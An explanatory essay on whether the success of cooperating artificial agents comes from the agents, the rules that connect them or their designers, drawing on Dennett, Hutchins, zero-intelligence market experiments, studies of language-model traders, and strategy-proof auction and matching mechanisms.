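# Where the understanding lives in engineered cooperation between artificial agents

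## What it means to ask where the understanding is

An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents range from a few lines of code that place bids in an auction to language models that write software, search the web and send one another messages. People now use economics, computer science and game theory to build systems in which many agents work together. When one of these systems works well, it is often unclear why. The agents may be clever, the rules governing their interactions may be so good that they don't need to be, or the builders may have anticipated nearly everything and left the agents little to decide. Anyone who wants to reuse the system elsewhere, or fix it when it fails, needs to know which explanation is correct.

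### The lift and its operator

Passenger lifts once had human operators who worked from a rulebook. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how automatic lifts took over the job. A rule might require the operator to pass a waiting passenger when the car was full, or to return to the ground floor in slack periods. A sensible operator could follow such rules and also understand the reasons for them. Engineers then turned the rules into a control program, which registers the load and the calls and skips a floor when the car is full. Stopping would waste everybody's time, but nothing in the controller represents that reason. The engineers knew it and may have written it in a comment beside the code, but the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, discards comments.

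Dennett calls the lift's condition "competence without comprehension", and he finds it in the history of computing too. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, he recalled that "computer" used to be a job title for people with mathematics degrees, who had to understand arithmetic to do the work, and that Alan Turing saw that this understanding was unnecessary. Here, competence means reliably producing the right outcome, with or without knowing why. Understanding means knowing enough about why an arrangement works to predict when it will fail and to repair it. This is narrower than Dennett's comprehension and easier to check. Like his, it comes in degrees. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls comprehension "partial and variable" even in human beings, and a lift engineer may understand the dispatching rules but have only a hazy idea of the motor.

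Mistakes about where the understanding is can be harmful. In The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel (2017) disputes most of what Dennett's book says about consciousness but calls its reflections on artificial intelligence wise. He quotes Dennett's warning that people will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and give them authority beyond their competence.

Somebody grasped the reasons in the case of the lift, but often nobody does. There is a reason why butterflies have eye-spots and why antelopes stot, or leap high, when a predator chases them, but neither animal needs to understand it. Dennett calls a reason that no mind represents a "free-floating rationale". In his review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, David Lindeman (2018) explains that such reasons can exist because natural selection preserves designs that serve some purpose, even though no designer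 had that purpose in mind. Public Discourse retells Dennett's example of an Australian termite castle that looks strikingly like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had reasons for shaping his church as he did, whereas no termite has the reasons that explain the castle's shape.

The lift is closer to the church because its owner can ask an engineer why it misbehaves, whereas a biologist who wants to know why the termite castle has chimneys must work out the answer from the castle. This difference can fade if the lift's engineers retire and leave no notes, since its owner may then have to work out the reasons for its design from the lift itself.

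Competence can also be spread so widely that no single person or device has much of it. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) studied the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship. To fix the ship's position near land, some members sight landmarks and report the bearings, another writes them down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart and reads off the position where they cross. The people who made the chart and plotting tools did much of the calculation long ago. Hutchins therefore treats the team and its instruments as a single computing system, and argues that a group has cognitive properties that cannot be predicted from those of its members. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, emphasizes how much the members' knowledge overlaps, and people who know something of each other's jobs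 can catch each other's errors.

### Agents, infrastructure, designers

The systems in the following sections have three layers where competence or understanding might lie. The agents are the programs that make choices. The infrastructure is everything between them that shapes their dealings, including market rules, message formats, shared databases, contracts, permissions and software that checks their work. The designers are the people who chose the agents or the infrastructure. In an office tower with six lifts, the program that drives each lift is an agent, and the panel that assigns calls to the lifts is infrastructure. On Hutchins's ship, the chart would be infrastructure and the agents would be human.

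Understanding, on the definition above, requires someone or something that can make predictions, which a chart or a market rule cannot do. The infrastructure can hold a great deal of competence, but it usually holds only a record of understanding, such as a manual or a comment in the code, which is useful to whoever can read it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each layer can produce cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

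| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 3 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a player who cooperates scores 2 and 0. Defecting is one point better whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end with 1 point each, although both would prefer the 2 points they would each get if both cooperated.

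Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switches from mutual defection drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches rises from 2 to 3. The definition considers only changes made by one player at a time, so an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome they could reach together. The definition also doesn't require the players to understand anything. Two programs that defect because of a single line of code are in equilibrium, as are two game theorists who defect.

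Self-interest alone leads to defection here, so cooperation needs another source, and there are several possibilities. Suppose the platform on which the players meet fines each defector 1.5 points. Defecting then yields 1.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, while cooperating still yields 2 and 0, so any player that can compare two numbers will cooperate. (Any fine above 1 would do.) In this case the infrastructure produces the cooperation. If there is no fine, but one company writes both programs and has them cooperate unconditionally, the designers produce it. A third possibility is that each program can read the other's code before it moves and cooperates only if it finds that the other will do the same; a stable pair of such programs is called a program equilibrium. In that case the agents themselves produce much of the cooperation when they play.

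All three cases look the same from outside, with two programs cooperating and getting 2 points each. The difference shows when one program is replaced by a newcomer that ignores the other's code and picks whichever move scores higher under the rules. On the platform with the fine, the newcomer cooperates and the outcome stays the same. Against the company's program, it defects and gets 3, while the company's program gets 0. The code-reading program predicts that the newcomer will defect and defects too, so both get 1.

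### Exchanging one layer at a time

That procedure, called the replacement test here, is the main tool for what follows. It consists of exchanging one layer, holding the others fixed, and measuring how the outcome changes. People have long done this informally. In his 2013 talk, Dennett describes an early speech-understanding system whose builders did not yet know how to program one of its stages. They hired a phonologist to do that stage by looking at pictures of the sound signal and guessing which speech sounds they showed, without being allowed to listen. Later the builders wrote a program for the stage and let him go. Economists have made a more drastic exchange, replacing the people in a market with traders that bid at random.

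It is a mistake to read the numerical result of a replacement test as a layer's share of the credit, as an invented example from the office tower shows. Suppose the owner can install one of three control programs in the lift cars, and can either let any car answer any call or give each car its own zone of floors. The figures are the percentage of passengers whom a car picks up within a minute.

| Control program | No zones | Zones |
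|---|---|---|
| Stops at every floor | 40 | 80 |
| Goes to the nearest call | 75 | 84 |
| Forecasts the calls | 80 | 85 |

Going from the worst corner of the table to the best gains 45 points. Whichever layer the owner adds first, the zones or the forecasting program, brings 40 of those points and the second brings 5, because each layer can make up for most of what the other lacks. Averaging over the two orders, as economists do to compute a Shapley value, gives each layer 22.5 points. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but the owner would not gain 22.5 points by adding either layer, in either order.

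The range of the comparison matters as much as the order. A consultant who tests only the two better programs will find that zones are worth 9 or 5 points, depending on the program, while forecasting is worth 5 or 1, and will conclude that the infrastructure matters more. If the trial also includes the crude program, the two layers matter equally. Both conclusions are correct for the cases they cover. A claim that the rules contribute most is therefore incomplete unless it names the agents, rules and conditions tested.

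Exchanging the layers is also difficult in practice. Agents are often written or trained for one infrastructure, so replacing it impairs them too. Designers are even harder to exchange, because their work is already part of the agents and the infrastructure before anyone runs a test. One can change the instructions they gave or hand the same brief to a different team, but one cannot remove their contribution from a finished lift.

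Even a clean result only concerns competence. If performance collapses when the control program is removed, the program was necessary, but it may not have contained any knowledge of why it worked. Better evidence comes from changing conditions and observing which layer foresees the problem and which one fixes it. Suppose a restaurant opens on the top floor, and the lunchtime crowd that used to travel down to the street now travels up. The control program keeps sending empty cars to the wrong floors until an engineer notices and rewrites the schedule.

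Hutchins describes a voyage on which the ship's gyrocompass failed and the navigation team had to work out by hand the corrections it had been supplying. Over the next series of position fixes, the members passed steps of the arithmetic back and forth until they settled into a division of labour that worked. By his account, they were using it before any of them could have described it. So a group can repair itself without any member understanding the repair, much as natural selection can fix a problem without understanding it. A repair is evidence of understanding when somebody says beforehand what will break and why the proposed change will help. It also matters who was allowed to act. If only the engineers can edit the schedule, only they will be seen to repair it, and an agent that had detected the problem would look the same as one that had not.

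In doubtful cases, Dennett puts the burden of proof on those who see comprehension. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) quotes his rule that if one can explain the observed competence without appealing to comprehension, one should not attribute any. The rule is a sound default for lifts. Applied carelessly, it would rule out understanding everywhere, since any system can be described as a sequence of small mechanical steps. Dennett himself gave a counterexample in *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992), a fable he retold later (Dennett, 2010). A wire joins two boxes. One button on the first box always turns on a red light on the second, and another always turns on a green one. Investigators tap the wire and find a string of 10,000 bits, different every time. They open the second box, find a computer, and trace each operation from the incoming string to the light,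 and nothing they find is mysterious. They still cannot say what the red-light strings have in common. The builders can explain that one button sends a true statement and the other a false one, and that the second box checks each statement against its store of facts. The investigators had a complete account of every step but had missed this regularity, which one would need in order to say when the lights will go wrong.

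### Which disputes a test can settle

A sceptic may reply that understanding is not the sort of thing that has a location, and that assigning it to a layer only labels a system that works. *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), a post on the blog New Savanna, makes this complaint about free-floating rationales, arguing that calling a pattern in nature a rationale adds nothing to the pattern and makes nothing more predictable.

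The complaint is half right. The usual explanation of the antelope's stotting is that it advertises fitness, so that a lion does better to chase something else. If that is right, lions should give up more often on animals that stot, and weak animals should stot less. But two biologists can disagree about whether to call the advantage a "reason" when no animal has it in mind, and still expect the same behaviour from the lions.

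Claims about artificial agents divide in the same way. Saying that the lift does not "really" understand its passengers is a remark about how to use a word, unless the speaker adds a prediction, such as that it will therefore not change its schedule when the restaurant opens. The dispute over whether Hutchins's team knows where the ship is, or only its members do, is also verbal as long as both sides expect the same fixes and the same errors. But his claim that a group's abilities depend on its organisation as well as its members can be tested, and he tested a version of it. He simulated communities of simple neural networks, varied how much the networks communicated, and found that more communication did not always make the group better. In this replacement test on the infrastructure, the result changed even though the individual networks stayed the same.

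When someone claims that the understanding lies in a particular place, it is useful to ask what they would expect to happen if a layer were replaced or the conditions changed. "The market knows the right price" implies no answer until someone adds how poorly the traders could reason before the price went wrong.

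## Markets that work when the traders understand nothing

Some markets work well even when the traders reason very poorly. The best-studied case is the continuous double auction, a relative of the system that runs many of the world's stock exchanges. It is "double" because buyers call out bids and sellers call out asks, and "continuous" because they can do so at any time while the market is open. A new bid counts only if it is higher than the current highest bid, and a new ask only if it is lower than the current lowest ask. As soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask, those two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was called first. In the version discussed here, each trade also cancels all other bids and asks.

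### Three buyers and three sellers

Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at $90, $70 and $30. Three sellers have one unit each, and supplying it would cost them $20, $40 and $80. The joint gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, because the price only moves money from one to the other. The largest possible total gain is $100, reached when the $90 and $70 buyers buy from the $20 and $40 sellers. Market efficiency is the share of that total that the traders realise. Economic theory predicts a price between $40 and $70, since at any price in that range exactly those four people want to trade.

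Now the traders are programs that don't try to get a good deal. Each offer comes from a trader picked at random. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asks a random amount between its cost and $100. One session might run as follows, in whole dollars.

| Who speaks | Quote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 70 | bids 38 | best bid is 38 |
| Seller, cost 80 | asks 91 | best ask is 91 |
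| Buyer, value 30 | bids 22 | no effect, since 38 is higher |
| Seller, cost 40 | asks 66 | best ask is 66 |
| Buyer, value 90 | bids 71 | trade at 66; gains 24 + 26 = 50 |
| Seller, cost 20 | asks 57 | best ask is 57 |
| Buyer, value 30 | bids 29 | best bid is 29 |
| Buyer, value 70 | bids 61 | trade at 57; gains 13 + 37 = 50 |

The $30 buyer and the $80 seller are left over and can never agree. The total gain is $100, so the efficiency is 100%.

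With worse luck, the $20 seller might have opened the session by asking $24, and the $30 buyer might then have bid $29. Those two would have traded for a joint gain of $10. The $90 buyer and the $40 seller could still have added $50, but the $70 buyer would have been left with only the $80 seller and unable to trade, so efficiency would have been 60%. Such a trade is rare. If the $30 buyer and the $20 seller each draw one price, the prices cross about one time in 48, compared with about one time in three for the $90 buyer and the same seller.

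These traders also do well in a cruder market, where buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, each draws a price, and they trade if the prices cross, until no profitable pair remains. Efficiency averages about 95% over all possible orders of trading. But if the limits are removed, so that every trader draws from the whole range between $0 and $100 regardless of its own value or cost, all six eventually trade. The total gain is then $190 of value minus $140 of cost, so efficiency in this example falls to 50%, whatever the order.

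### Gode and Sunder's experiment

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how the economist Shyam Sunder came to random traders by accident. Many people blamed program trading for the stock market crash of 1987, and Sunder was sceptical enough to start a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by keyboard in a double auction, and prices soon settled in the low eighties, as theory predicted. Then they wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded, yet prices settled in the same range, with more noise. When the students asked for a program to compete against, Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a one-line strategy, which was to pick a random price that would not cause a loss. A market of twelve copies was about as efficient as the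 market of students, so the two men spent months looking for a bug.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared three kinds of trader: graduate business students, random programs that could not bid above their value or ask below their cost, and random programs without that constraint. Each market had twelve traders and prices from 1 to 200, and the experimenters used five patterns of supply and demand. No trader had access to the others' values or costs. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews the design.

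| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | close to 99% | converged quickly |
| Random, with the constraint | close to 99% | noisy, drifting towards the predicted price |
| Random, without it | 90% or less | did not converge |

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". The students did show one effect of learning, as their profits moved slightly closer to the theoretical ones from one trading day to the next, while the random programs' profits did not.

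The case for structure became stronger when the two economists kept the random traders and changed the rules, which is a replacement test on the infrastructure. One of the results Sunder summarises is easy to derive. A seller has one unit that costs nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at a smaller amount, β. If the seller hands the unit to a random person, someone from the crowd almost certainly gets it, and efficiency is about β, which may be close to zero. If the unit goes to the highest bidder and bids are binding, someone in the crowd will bid almost β. The buyer who values the unit at 1 bids a random amount between 0 and 1, so that buyer loses with probability β. Each loss wastes 1 − β, so the expected waste is β(1 − β), which reaches its maximum of a quarter when β is one half.

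Two simple rules raise the worst case from 0% to 75%. The traders who would do the most damage by winning bid too low to win often, and a trader who can win often does little damage. No trader needs to know this for the rules to work. Letting sellers quote prices as well raises the worst case to 81% if the bidding continues for several rounds, but the worst case is 50% if it stops after one.

### Who supplies the constraint

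The critics accept these numbers but dispute their interpretation. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) argue that the constraint is wrongly called "market discipline". An exchange has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it has no reason to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, and it couldn't do so because it doesn't know that value. They point out that enforcing such a rule would require interrogation, searches and the confiscation of surplus cash. Economists call a trader's refusal of every losing deal individual rationality, which is a property of the trader. Since the random programs did well with this property and badly without it, Gjerstad and Shachat credit the traders' behaviour.

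Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the constraint belongs, and Sunder now comes close to agreeing. His 2023 chapter assumes outright that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", though he considers this condition so weak that it hardly differs from having to pay one's bills. But Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they call individual rationality sufficient for an efficient outcome. In the example above, traders who never accept a loss can still end at 60% efficiency. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a starker case with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade is profitable but the total profit is only 5 out of a possible 15. Efficiency also depends on the right buyers and sellers trading with each other. Randomness within the limits helps to match them, and the auction's preference for better quotes helps more.

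Each side has in effect changed one layer and held the other fixed. Removing the constraint while keeping the auction lowers efficiency, and so does removing the auction's rules while keeping the constraint. Neither result shows that one layer alone produces the efficiency.

Tubaro also argues that the constrained programs have some rationality, though they fall well short of maximising anything. They take any deal that leaves them no worse off, like a shopper who buys whenever the price is below what she would be willing to pay. She finds a further hidden assumption in the requirement that a program with several units to buy must buy the most valuable one first. She compares this to an example by the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, in which a household buys water for its basic needs before it buys water for the fountain. Anyone who consistently buys in this order has ranked their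 needs, which no auction rule requires them to do.

In the experiment, Gode and Sunder assigned the traders' values and wrote the software that blocked loss-making bids, so in that sense the competence came from the designers. A company can do the same today by giving its purchasing agent a maximum price and having the trading platform reject anything higher. The platform then enforces the limit, but somebody still has to know what the purchase is worth.

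### Efficient trades at the wrong prices

The dispute over prices is partly about what "convergence" means. In a market of random traders, buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave. The remaining traders can trade only within a narrower range of prices, so the last trades of a period take place near the predicted price. Prices scatter again when everyone returns for the next period. Gode and Sunder called the narrowing convergence, but Gjerstad and Shachat require prices to settle and stay settled. They measured the scatter within a period and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past quotes to estimate how likely a price was to succeed, then chose the most profitable one. Reproducing the human pattern therefore took a little learning as well as the auction's rules.

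The average price can be wrong as well. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders trade at the predicted price on average only if supply and demand are roughly mirror images. Cliff (2008) explains why in his lecture *Market-Based Systems*. Trades happen where the range of likely bids overlaps the range of likely asks, and the middle of that overlap need not be the equilibrium price. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $50. Random sellers never ask less than $50 and nearly always ask more, so the average price must be higher. Yet every buyer who values the good at more than $50 may still get one, and efficiency may be 100%.

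This limits Gode and Sunder's result but doesn't overturn it. Efficiency depends only on who trades, and the price determines how they divide the gains, so a market can be efficient even when its prices are a poor guide to what goods are worth. Cliff and Bruten's remedy was ZIP, a slightly cleverer program that keeps a profit margin. It raises the margin when other traders' deals suggest that it could have got a better price, and lowers it when competitors are undercutting it. Its prices came much closer to those of human traders.

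### Markets as support for simple minds

In *Economic Reason*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1997) treats this kind of dependence on outside structure as normal. He describes human reason as a series of adaptive responses, made under severe time pressure and closely fitted to external structures and circumstances. On this view, a market is scaffolding that lets people with limited foresight do well, much as the chart did for Hutchins's navigators. The random trader is the extreme case because it does almost no reasoning of its own.

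Some of the best evidence for Clark's reading comes from experiments with people. Gjerstad and Shachat recall that in 1948 Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle, and found volatile prices and large unrealised gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith replaced the private haggling with a public double auction, and prices quickly approached the theoretical level, though his participants presumably understood economics no better than Chamberlin's.

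However, a market's rules help only traders who use them as intended. Random traders don't try to take anyone else's share of the gains, but intelligent ones may. In a double auction, an intelligent buyer can often do better for itself by bidding less than the good is worth to it. (Some other auctions are strategy-proof, which means that stating one's true value is always the best policy.) The success of random traders therefore leaves open whether intelligent ones would do as well.

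### What cleverer traders do to the auction

An early warning came from a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, where more than 30 trading programs competed in double auctions for $10,000 in prizes. Cliff describes the winner, Todd Kaplan's "sniper", which waited while the other programs bid against one another and traded once the best bid and the best ask were close together. It beat programs that used elaborate statistical forecasts. But it relied on prices that the other programs' bidding had established, and it performed poorly against copies of itself, because there are no quotes to act on when every trader waits for the others.

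Intelligent traders can also do damage when all of them submit quotes. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, put language models into a double auction with three buyers and three sellers and told each to maximise its own gain. They kept the models, rules and 30 test markets fixed and varied what each trader knew about the others. With coarse disclosure, each trader learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Full disclosure added everyone's exact figures. The table gives the percentage of possible gains realised by five of the ten models, with copies of one model playing all six traders.

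| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Nine of the ten models did worse when they knew more. Their quotes still ranked the traders well enough that the resulting pairs could have realised more than 99% of the gains, but the bids and asks no longer met. Every model asked for more above its cost when selling, and all but one bid further below its value when buying. In the earlier example, a seller with a cost of $20 who sees a buyer with a value of $90 is tempted to ask $85, while that buyer, seeing the $20, is tempted to offer $25. They don't trade, although both would have gained at any price in between. Performance fell most in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because there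 was more gain to bargain over.

With coarse disclosure, all five models in the table are within about five points of one another, so it hardly matters which one trades, but with full disclosure they are thirty points apart. As with the lift programs and their zones, the value of one layer depends on the other. Mixing models did not solve the problem, since all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried lost between 4.9 and 14.6 points under full disclosure.

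So cleverer traders can undo what the rules supply, at least in this auction. It was harsher than Gode and Sunder's because all traders submitted a single price at the same time, and a seller who asked too much could not lower it. The models also worked at a low reasoning setting. In a bargaining game from the same study, when the negotiators knew each other's figures, lengthening the conversation from two messages to six raised the evenness of Claude Opus 5.5's agreements from 0.24 to 0.92, where 1 is an equal split. Several rounds of bidding might repair much of the damage in the auction too. It would also be useful to run random traders through the same 30 markets, since they do badly in a single round.

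Withholding information does not always help. When two agents bartered ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values raised the realised gains of nine of the ten models because good trades were harder to find. It also matters who receives the information. In the two-good version, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a third copy of the model, which acted as a mediator and proposed a trade for both sides to accept or reject. The result came close to the maximum, while agents that knew the same values and bargained directly did worse than agents that knew only the rankings. However, the mediator was also told to maximise the joint gain, so the test changed the goal as well as who received the information.

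### A town where hardly anyone changed a price

Language-model traders can also fail by doing too little. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses where they could set prices and pay wages. The paper compares runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many.

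Business revenue rose 4.62 times, but total wages rose by only 3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus, whether tourists were many or few. In a textbook economy, some of the extra revenue would reach workers through higher wages, and busy restaurants would raise their prices. Twenty randomly chosen agents each received a grant of 5,000 rupees and still held 96.7% of the money about thirteen days later.

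Gode and Sunder's software repeatedly prompted the random traders for new prices, so their prices changed constantly even though the programs had no reason to change them. In the town, prices began at fixed values and changed only when an owner chose to use the price-setting tool, which no rule required. Owners used it about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 tool calls.

The agents' own dispositions mattered too. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model with another, every outcome they measured changed, whereas deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. Both models were small, and a stronger one might change prices more readily. A simpler test would keep the same model and require each owner to set prices afresh every morning. If wages and prices then followed demand, the lack of such a rule would explain why they hadn't before. If they still didn't move, the cause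 would be how the owners make decisions.

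## Auctions and matching rules that do the strategic reasoning for the participants

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction that removes the temptation buyers face in a double auction to bid less than a good is worth to them. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, quotes Vickrey's observation that bidders then need only decide what the article is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

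### Values of 10, 7 and 4

Suppose three bidders value a painting at $10, $7 and $4. If all three bid their values, the first wins, pays $7 and gains $3. The table shows what each could get by bidding a different amount while the other two still bid their values.

| Bidder | Truthful bid | Lower bid | Higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 | wins at 7, gains 3 | gains 3 if the bid is above 7, otherwise loses the painting | still gains 3 |
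| Value 7 | gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0 up to a bid of 10; above that, wins at 10 and is 3 worse off |
| Value 4 | gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0 up to a bid of 10; above that, wins at 10 and is 6 worse off |

No bidder can do better than bidding her true value, even if the others lie. Let *v* be her value and *h* the highest bid among her rivals. If she bids above *h*, she wins, pays *h* and gains *v* − *h*. If she bids below *h*, she gains nothing. She cannot change *h*, so her bid only determines which of these two results she gets, and bidding *v* gets her the better one. Bidding more than *v* changes the result only if *h* falls between *v* and her bid, and then she wins but overpays. Bidding less changes it only if *h* falls between her bid and *v*, and then she misses a profit.

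Vickrey's auction is strategy-proof, meaning that a bidder can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $10 to one bidder, and the highest rival bid is $7. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, she would like to offer one cent more than $7, but she has to guess what her rivals will bid. In Vickrey's auction she doesn't need to guess, because if she wins, she pays the lowest price at which she could have won.

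### The revelation principle

Economists use the word "mechanism" for any rule that turns participants' messages into an outcome and payments. According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a second mechanism in which participants report what they privately know, truth-telling is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same.

The proof builds the second mechanism out of the first. In the first, participant *i* privately knows θᵢ and sends *sᵢ*(θᵢ), the message that *i*'s equilibrium strategy prescribes, and a rule *g* turns everyone's messages into an outcome. The second asks participants to report what they know, works out the messages their strategies prescribe for those reports, and applies *g* to those messages. If everyone reports truthfully, the outcome is the same as in the first. If *i* could gain by reporting a false θᵢ′, the gain would come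 from the mechanism sending *sᵢ*(θᵢ′) on *i*'s behalf. But *i* could have sent that message in the first mechanism, against the same messages from the others, and gained there too, which is impossible if the original strategies were in equilibrium.

In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a common maximum, each bidder in equilibrium bids two-thirds of her value. A different mechanism can ask bidders for their values and calculate these lower bids for them. A bidder who values the item at $10 reports $10, and the mechanism bids $6.67 for her. If hers is the highest value, she wins and pays $6.67. She doesn't need to reason about her rivals because the mechanism, rather than the bidder, calculates the bid.

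Building the bidders' strategies into the mechanism works only under two conditions. First, the designer must know what the bidders would otherwise have needed to know, such as how many of them there are and how their values are spread. Two-thirds is the right fraction for three bidders with evenly spread values, but for two bidders it would be a half. The designer doesn't need this knowledge if the original strategies were best whatever the others did, because the new mechanism is then strategy-proof. Second, participants must actually tell the truth. The theorem establishes only that truth-telling is an equilibrium, and there may be others. Even in Vickrey's auction, if the $7 bidder bids $20 and the others bid nothing, no one can gain by changing a bid alone, and the painting goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

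### Whether people see that the truth is safe

A bidder who understood the argument about *h* would be truthful in any auction with Vickrey's payment rule, but people are much more truthful in some versions than in others. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up quit. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a sealed bid, yet bidders in laboratory experiments bid closer to their true values in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid version.

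Li explains the difference with a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a player could depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy. Sealed bids fail this test because the $10 bidder's best result from bidding $11 is winning for almost nothing, while her worst result from bidding $10 is getting nothing. To see that $10 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two against each possible rival bid. With a clock at $6, quitting gives her nothing, and staying until $10 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price has passed $10, staying can't bring her a profit. She can work this out without considering the other bidders.

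Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who knows what each choice might lead to, but cannot compare the choices case by case, can still recognise it as safe. He then tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Half the groups played auctions with sealed bids and half played auctions with a clock. In another game, the four players divided four cash prizes of known value in order of priority. In some groups, the players submitted ranked lists and a computer gave each player the highest-ranked prize remaining on their list. In others, the players picked a prize when their turn came. Li later had new players play this game just once, for stakes twelve times as high.

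| Game | Measure of error | Bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | average distance of the price from the truthful price | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | same | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prizes, ten rounds | games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
| Prizes, once, higher stakes | same | 40% | 8% |

If everyone had bid truthfully, the winner of an auction would have gained about $4 on average, so the early errors under sealed bids were twice as large as that gain. The errors in the lists are more surprising, because players only had to put four sums of money in order. 29% of the lists were wrong, most often because the player had swapped the two best prizes.

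It is less clear which feature of the clock helps. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the clock's features separately. Watching the price rise and learning when rivals dropped out both improved bidding. Deciding step by step, the feature on which Li's definition depends, added no significant improvement.

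A clock auction also requires less trust. An auctioneer who opens a sealed bid of $10 could invent a rival bid of $9.99, and a bidder who suspects this has good reason to bid less. With a clock, a dishonest auctioneer can still push the price up, but he doesn't know when the bidder will quit, so her best plan is still to stay until the price reaches $10. Li proved more generally that the obviously strategy-proof rules are the ones an organiser can run while making only promises that each participant could catch him breaking.

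### Doctors, students and parents

Outside the laboratory, strategy-proof rules assign doctors to hospitals and children to schools. The usual rule is deferred acceptance. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school drops a student it was holding if a higher-priority one arrives. The process ends when there are no more rejections. Listing a long shot first doesn't hurt a student's chances at her second choice, because that school considers her exactly as it would have if she had listed it first.

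Many participants don't act as if they knew that ranking truthfully is their best strategy. For *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 American medical students days after they submitted their real rankings to the national residency match. The students entered a simulated match that used the same algorithm, with five hospital programmes worth between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards. Ranking the programmes by value was the best strategy, but 23.3% of the students didn't do so. Distrust of the organisers can't explain much of this, since 97.3% trusted them to run the algorithm honestly. In an earlier survey at 23 medical schools, reported in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones found that 17% of students described their real rankings as untruthful, though only 5% gave strategic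 reasons.

In some real matches, the rankings themselves show that applicants made mistakes. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* found that applicants to psychology programmes in Israel often reported preferring a place without funding to the same place with it. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) reports that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of those choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600.

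*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the lowest rate of truth-telling here. Parents ranked seven invented schools for cash, and only 26% were truthful under deferred acceptance. The rates were not really different, at 29% and 23%, under two rules that participants can sometimes manipulate to their advantage. Yet 88% of participants had passed a quiz on how their rule worked. Evidently a person can follow each step of an algorithm without seeing why honesty is safe, like the investigators in Dennett's fable of the two boxes.

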